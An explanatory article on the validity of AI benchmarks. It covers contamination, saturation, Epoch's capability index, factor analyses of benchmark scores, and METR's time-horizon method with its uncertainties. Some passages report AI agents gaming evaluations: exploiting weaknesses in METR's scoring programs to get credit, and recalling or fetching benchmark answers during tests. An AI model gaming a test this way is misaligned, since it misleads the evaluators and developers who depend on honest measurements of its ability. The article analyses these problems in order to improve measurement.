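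Benchmarks named for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models alike, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations among tests of bias, for example, were frequently close to zero or negative. Some of these tests may be poorly built, but "bias" may also cover several largely unrelated things. Desai and colleagues don't treat the low correlations as proof of poor construction.

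The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues confirmed this using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that assumes an AI system has a single ability and another that assumes a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both to predict answers they had held back. If the two benchmarks measure different abilities, the second model should predict those answers better.

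The gain from assuming separate abilities was 0.016 for a pair of reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The assumption therefore helped no more across the two labels than within one. The gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

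A higher score on a reasoning benchmark might be equally good evidence that AI is getting better at recalling facts. This doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because the models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest will probably outperform the smallest at nearly everything. Similarly, reading and arithmetic would look inseparable in a group of children aged five to fifteen. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which factor analysis might help to do.

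They also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure something other than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a better score may only mean that the model reasons better.

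Scoring method also affected which benchmarks agreed. Benchmarks that use a language model to grade written answers ranked models similarly even when they were named for different concepts. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from the rest, sharing this format strongly predicted agreement, but sharing a concept no longer did.

Comparing tests with each other can't show whether any of them matters outside testing. That depends on criterion validity, the extent to which scores agree with an outcome people care about for its own sake, such as job performance. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development, but it inferred this from the benchmark's faulty tests and from signs that models had seen the answers. It didn't compare scores with the quality of models' work on real projects. Epoch's trial of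 models on its own staff's tasks is closer to a proper check, and so are studies of productivity.

Few benchmark makers provide evidence of this kind. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 53.4% offered some evidence that it was valid. That standard was low, since a paper could meet it by suggesting that its design better captured what users want. The other 46.6% may include good benchmarks, but those papers give readers no evidence of validity. The review covers only papers presented at conferences up to 2024, so it may miss influential benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

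### Contamination, weak elicitation and saturation

Contamination raises scores. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" setting that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the software version that had introduced the setting. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark. Defective tests had been lowering scores while contamination raised them, so the total could look plausible even though both errors were large.

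OpenAI checked other companies' models by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns about each problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a problem's description and the published fix when given only the problem's identification number.

Models can also find answers during the test itself. Many coding tasks come from public projects, and the fix may still be in the project's stored history or on the web. Cursor, which makes programming software, removed that history, blocked most internet access and repeated a benchmark called SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than 1 point higher under normal conditions than under the stricter ones, but the later Opus 4.8 scored 9.1 points higher. If the difference came from answers the models had found, more than eight points of the apparent improvement between the two versions weren't improvement in programming. Cursor has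 a commercial interest, since it promotes its own benchmark, and blocking internet access may have removed legitimate help too. An error that grows as models get better is especially harmful to estimates of the rate of improvement, because it doesn't cancel out when versions are compared, as a constant error would.

Weak elicitation, meaning test conditions that fail to bring out what a model can do, lowers scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from before Astra's release. ARC's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3% after OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced the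 dropped messages with a summary. OpenAI had reason to publicise the result because it sells both the model and the service with these settings, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

Saturation doesn't raise or lower a score so much as squeeze the scores of the best models together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score they are likely to reach. Their index takes the gap between the first and fifth models, s₁ − s₅, and divides it by the standard error (SE) of that gap:

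R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and near 0 when it is large. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how one estimates the chance variation. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on a test of 400 questions. The index is 0.84 if the test counts as 20 questions, which makes the benchmark saturated, but only 0.03 if it counts as 400, which doesn't. When they tried the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another are therefore safer than the claim that half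 of all benchmarks are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish between a test that the best models have mastered and one on which they are all stuck at 30%. If the benchmark is valid, mastery means that models can do what it was meant to test. But scores level off in both cases, and on a mastered test they would stay flat even if the models kept improving at harder work, so saturation would make progress look slower than it is.

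### Repairs and what they cost

Benchmark makers know about most of these faults and have ways to reduce them. Bean and colleagues recommend that makers define the ability precisely, control for other skills the tasks require, choose tasks that represent the whole ability, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models, analysing the errors models make, and explaining why the score supports the claim about the ability.

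Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. It does well on several points because its makers wrote new problems, drew on varied starting material and reported repeated runs. But it has no held-out questions, and models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind that researchers wrote. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it as evidence of logical reasoning needs a further argument.

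Keeping the questions private is the usual defence against contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were just as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy also depends on who has access to the questions and on what terms. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer did not disclose their partnership until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Keeping the answers private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

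Fresh questions avoid some of this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. Models therefore had no published solutions to memorise, and the benchmark needs no answer sheet that could contain errors. Every model gets the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. With scores that low, the benchmark can't separate most models from one another, and it covers a rare kind of mathematical work. Each problem also stops being fresh once someone publishes a solution.

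A third approach is to revise the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired faulty tasks and dropped saturated ones. Its developers also ran the tasks with plenty of time and memory to find a setting at which the machine no longer affected the result, and this version has fewer timeouts and errors than the last. But revision has to continue, since at least 82 defective problems survived the revision that produced SWE-bench Verified. New versions also make scores harder to compare over time, because older models must be retested on the corrected FrontierMath before their results can be compared with new ones.

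Adding error bars is the easiest improvement. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and publishes the average score with its uncertainty. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck in a single run, and a calculation like the one for GPQA-Diamond shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions. Neither accounts for faults in the benchmark itself. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, had a statistical margin of about 3.4 points either way, but OpenAI found defects in problems that made up 16.4% of the test.

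## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if their ability is fairly close to its difficulty. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to explain why no single benchmark can track progress for long.

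Averaging scores across benchmarks can be misleading because models are rarely tested on the same ones. A model from 2022 mostly has scores on tests that are now easy, and a model from 2026 mostly on hard ones, so the older model could have the higher average even if it is less capable. To compare them, an analyst needs to know how much harder the newer tests are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general index, estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability at the same time.

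### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The ECI uses item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is a model's capability, its value on the index. D is a benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope, α, sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise as models get more capable. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

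A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The two models are 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

The same improvement in a model can raise its score much more on one benchmark than on another because benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see more than twice the gain seen by someone who followed only WeirdML.

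The formula can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. For example, an old model might take only an easy test and score 73%, while a new model takes only a hard test and scores 27%. A third model takes both and scores 95% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0.

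1. The old model's 73% puts it at 1, and the third model's 95% puts it at about 3.
2. The third model's 12% puts it 2 units below the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 5.
3. The new model's 27% puts it 1 unit below the hard test, at 4, which is 3 units ahead of the old model.

Test designers call this linking. The result depends on the scores of the model in the middle. If that model had scored 27% instead of 12% on the hard test because it had seen some of the answers, the hard test would be rated 4 and the new model 3, and the measured progress would shrink by a third. With hundreds of overlapping scores, one bad result matters much less, but an error that affects many models' scores in the same direction can still distort the scale.

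### The record since GPT-4

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number possible if every model had taken every test. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would fit the scores equally well, so they fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

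On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 1.81, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues did not build this rise into the formula, which doesn't use release dates or computing power.

The current ECI uses the same formula with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give each model a central estimate and a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near either end of the scale are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model describes its position relative to them.

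Converting the 2025 estimates to the newer scale gives a rough history in which GPT-4 scores about 125, o1 scores about 141, and the best models gain about 13 points a year. Epoch later estimated a similar rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. GPT-6 Astra led the index in autumn 2026. The lead has changed hands at irregular intervals, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time in the lead as a record.

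Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's ECI may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch also says an ECI value is meaningless on its own, because only comparisons between models are informative. That leaves open whether ten points represent the same gain everywhere on the scale.

The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, including errors in answer keys and differences between harnesses. Some scores come from the models' developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results.

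### Where a single number misleads

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They still chose this simplest version to see whether it would work, and it mostly did. They compared predicted with actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

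The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was close to the general index, and he named the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

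Epoch therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected from a model at 160, but less well elsewhere. A very specialised model may get a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field.

The general index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and a different set could produce a different index even if its scores were equally accurate. The 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's overall score rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data.

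Putting people on the same scale as AI models is even harder. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

### Why benchmarks rise and fall together

A single index works as well as it does because models that score highly on one benchmark tend to score highly on others. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tests across 4,395 models. It also describes two earlier studies with similar results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 across 29 models, and Ilić and Gignac (2024) found 0.73 across 591.

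Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test results over a century ago, and they use factor analysis to study it. The method treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus a part specific to that test. The weights are called loadings.

If two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on one general factor, any two of them should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.85 instead, while the mathematics benchmarks still correlate with the coding benchmarks at 0.64, the general factor can't explain the extra correlation. The analyst may then add a factor for mathematics.

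Factors summarise how the models in a sample differ, so a strong general factor doesn't show that each model has a single mechanism inside it. A wide range of model sizes, like the one in Desai and colleagues' study, can produce a strong general factor on its own.

### Why researchers find different numbers of factors

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, while *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026, preprint) found one. The studies used different models, different tests and different rules for when to stop adding factors.

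| Study | Models in the factor analysis | Factors kept | How the number was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 3 | Comparison with random data |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 2, one of them general | Fit of proposed structures |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 8 | Size of each factor and total variation covered |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 5 | Comparison with random data |
| Zhu | 96 | 1 | Comparison with random data |

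Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than one would expect from random numbers in a table of the same size. Maimon and colleagues instead used the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors that account for more variation than a single benchmark does, and also required the factors to cover 85% of the variation. The choice of rule can change the number of factors found in the same data. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule both indicated one factor, but a third method, which rewards a closer fit and penalises complexity, indicated four.

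The choice of tests matters too, because a wider range of tasks gives an analyst more chances to find separate groups. Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks that included summarising documents, holding conversations and making ethical judgements. Kearns used only multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. Burnell and colleagues let theirs correlate, and their comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If a general ability affects every test, forcing the factors to be uncorrelated spreads its effect across several factors, so eight uncorrelated factors do not rule out a strong general ability.

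The factors' names can make them seem more definite than they are. Maimon and colleagues used language models to suggest a name for each factor based on the tasks with the highest loadings. One factor, "precision and fidelity", combines a mathematics test with a test of summarising. They say eight factors is a practical level of detail for their tasks and don't claim it is the one correct number.

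Ilić and Gignac started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI. They couldn't get an acceptable fit with the abilities in that theory, so they settled on a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. These results give no reason to expect AI abilities to divide into the same ten domains as human abilities, though grading an AI on those domains may still be useful.

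### Whether the general factor is just size

Many AI models have a published parameter count, so researchers can compare a model's size with its test scores. Kearns argues that earlier researchers mistook the effect of size for a general ability. In his standard analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and size explained nearly half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.474).

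Kearns then built a model in which size influences the factors and scores can follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. Instead of one dominant factor, this model had two of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. He concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size.

Kearns's results support a weaker conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the two largest factors still held 41% and 37%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. In a separate check, removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement remained. His model had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting scores on withheld tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

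Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on individual tests. But even among models of the same size, those that do well on some tests tend to do well on many others, perhaps because they have better training data or methods.

### One factor, but better predictions from several

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. He took 548 model configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. After he removed those with too few scores, 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks remained. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and he used those for his factor analysis.

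Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, a test of professional tasks, imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. Zhu tested whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something the others don't. He set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

The first candidate factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 benchmarks, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. He also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505).

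Zhu then removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold he had set in advance. The 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so it is unclear how much of the factor's dominance reflects release dates.

The four economic benchmarks didn't form their own factor under Zhu's main rule. When he extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did a test of broad knowledge and a test of hard coding tasks that he had classed as non-economic. That makes it difficult to call the factor a separate ability to do paid work.

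In his other test, he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11, fitting each prediction on four-fifths of the models and checking it on the rest. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and three factors also did better on average for the eight other benchmarks.

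These results can both be right. A new factor has to stand out from random noise, which is difficult with only 96 configurations, but differences too small to stand out can still improve a prediction. The benchmarks could share a strong general tendency and still contain some further information about what each model is good at.

The prediction result warrants caution. The advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although these were less accurate overall. The plain average also gives every benchmark equal weight, so some of the gain from three factors could come from better weights rather than additional abilities. Zhu withheld the four economic benchmarks one at a time, so the other three could help predict the hidden one. His preprint also covers only one leaderboard on one day.

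### What it means for AI to improve in general

An index is good evidence that AI is improving in general if "in general" means across the kinds of tests the index includes. A reasonable change of benchmarks probably wouldn't reverse GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, which is about 25 points on the rough conversion to the ECI scale, but it might reverse a lead of a point or two.

The factor studies don't show whether one underlying ability is growing or companies are improving their models subject by subject, because either could produce a general factor that tracks release dates.

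A rising index is therefore weak evidence about abilities its benchmarks don't test. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complicated board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they seemed to struggle. The general index had been rising for years, and someone who followed only that index would have had little reason to expect this result.

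## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time, a unit people already understand, unlike points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

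METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses task length because AI agents often seem to have the skill or knowledge for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together, so longer tasks should be harder for them.

### From human times to a time horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version that METR adopted in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take about 30 hours. One task, which takes people about eight hours, is to speed up a program that simulates share trading without removing any of its features. Each task comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

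METR then pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the length of the task is 4 hours rather than 5. METR couldn't get valid times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

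Next, METR picks a harness for the model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each of the main tasks. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, and t is the task's human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%. α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task's length doubles. METR fits α and β separately for each model, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the right side equals 0.

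Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.6. On a task of 480 minutes, its log odds are −0.6, which is a 35% chance of success. To find its 80% horizon:

1. The log odds of 80% are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
2. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so reaching 1.39 takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 halvings.
3. The 80% horizon is 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

The same model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR gives this as one reason for not publishing 99% horizons, since measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate.

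A horizon measures how difficult tasks are and has little to do with how long an AI agent keeps working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore doesn't explain much of the variation in the model's success, even in the field the measure was made for.

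### Why the latest estimates vary so much

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The top of that interval is about four times the bottom. For Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, the estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the top was about thirteen times the bottom.

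To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, but it has few that are long enough for the best models to fail. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, the number that took at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

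Even 31 tasks is a small sample. Suppose each took exactly eight hours and β were 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 18 of them, and a model with a 24-hour horizon about 22. Doubling the horizon would add only about four completed tasks, and chance alone could easily change the count by three. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

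Running a model more times on the same tasks doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent, the model would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. It actually did so in 83%. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than one run on each of six different tasks.

When a model completes nearly every task, the tests put almost no upper limit on its estimated time horizon. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

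The estimates also depend on statistical choices. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It probably explains why Becker recalled 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 when the published figure was 12 hours.

Cheating has an even larger effect. An agent can get credit by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program rather than doing the task. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. If a capability is what a model can do when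 it tries, a run spent cheating doesn't show whether the model has it. But discarding those runs would leave even less data about tasks that are already scarce.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a good programmer willing to spend four weeks on it.

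METR has since extended its tests, and in November 2026 it published a new round in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new collection includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should restore an upper limit to the estimates for strong models. They will also make the results depend more on estimates of how long people take, unless METR can pay people to do the longest tasks.

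### Why a tenfold increase can be a small gain

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a function of it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and all 26 AI models share the same f. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can bend to follow the data, but Nguyen and Fithian don't allow it to fall, so a longer task can never count as easier on average.

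Their second model of the data adds item response theory, the approach behind Epoch's index, and gives every task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows similar tasks to all be harder or all be easier than their length suggests, and the task effect allows the same for a single task. The model also allows repeated runs on one task to agree more often than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian calculate a horizon by averaging over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have.

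They then checked whether the new curves predicted success better. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their baseline was a version of METR's formula in which all AI models share one β. This version had beaten METR's usual one on 11 of the 12 measures of accuracy, and both of their models beat it on all 12.

Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The reanalysis moved some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the gain in accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new curves comes from the combined data. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes earlier estimates more than recent ones.

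The change comes from a stretch between 2 and 30 minutes where f is almost flat, so tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model just short of the ability needed for tasks in this range fails most of them, and its horizon is around 2 minutes. A slight improvement lets it complete most of them, and its horizon jumps to around 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but equal rises on the chart can represent unequal gains in ability. They also warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line formula would not reveal.

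In METR's formula, α is an estimate of ability that analysts can plot without converting to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the α values from their second model to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, and the values matched the chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons, which they consider more accurate, matched it less well. METR's chart may therefore represent ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Both sets of numbers come from the same tasks and runs, so the match isn't independent support for METR.

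Nguyen and Fithian turn this into a checklist for any attempt to express AI ability in familiar units:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that completing them means having the ability we care about?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI model's ability explain the results well?
3. Does the unit mean the same thing across tasks, does that meaning capture something people want to know, and have researchers measured it accurately?
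4. Does the unit predict how difficult tasks are for AI?
5. Do equal differences in the unit represent equal gains? If not, can analysts correct for it?

They examine only the last two questions and assume the answers to the others are yes. Most of METR's critics doubt one of those assumptions.

### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure indicates almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they need. None involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or are unforgiving of mistakes.

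METR concedes most of this. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. Witkin and METR therefore mostly agree about replacing workers. But Witkin goes too far when he adds that it is hard to say what of substance we learn from the measure, because it is a fairly good measure of which models can do longer, well-specified software tasks.

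METR's November tests include some of the missing kinds of work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models did poorly.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He points out that a model can have a long horizon and still fail half the time, and that unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI. He was responding to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, and he notes that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard were 80%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher levels.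 That is a reasonable answer to someone asking how fast models are improving, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

The choice of success threshold matters when comparing METR's results with those from real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate how long real research tasks can be before AI's success rate falls below 80%. He estimated about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He concluded that projections based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times too high, respectively.

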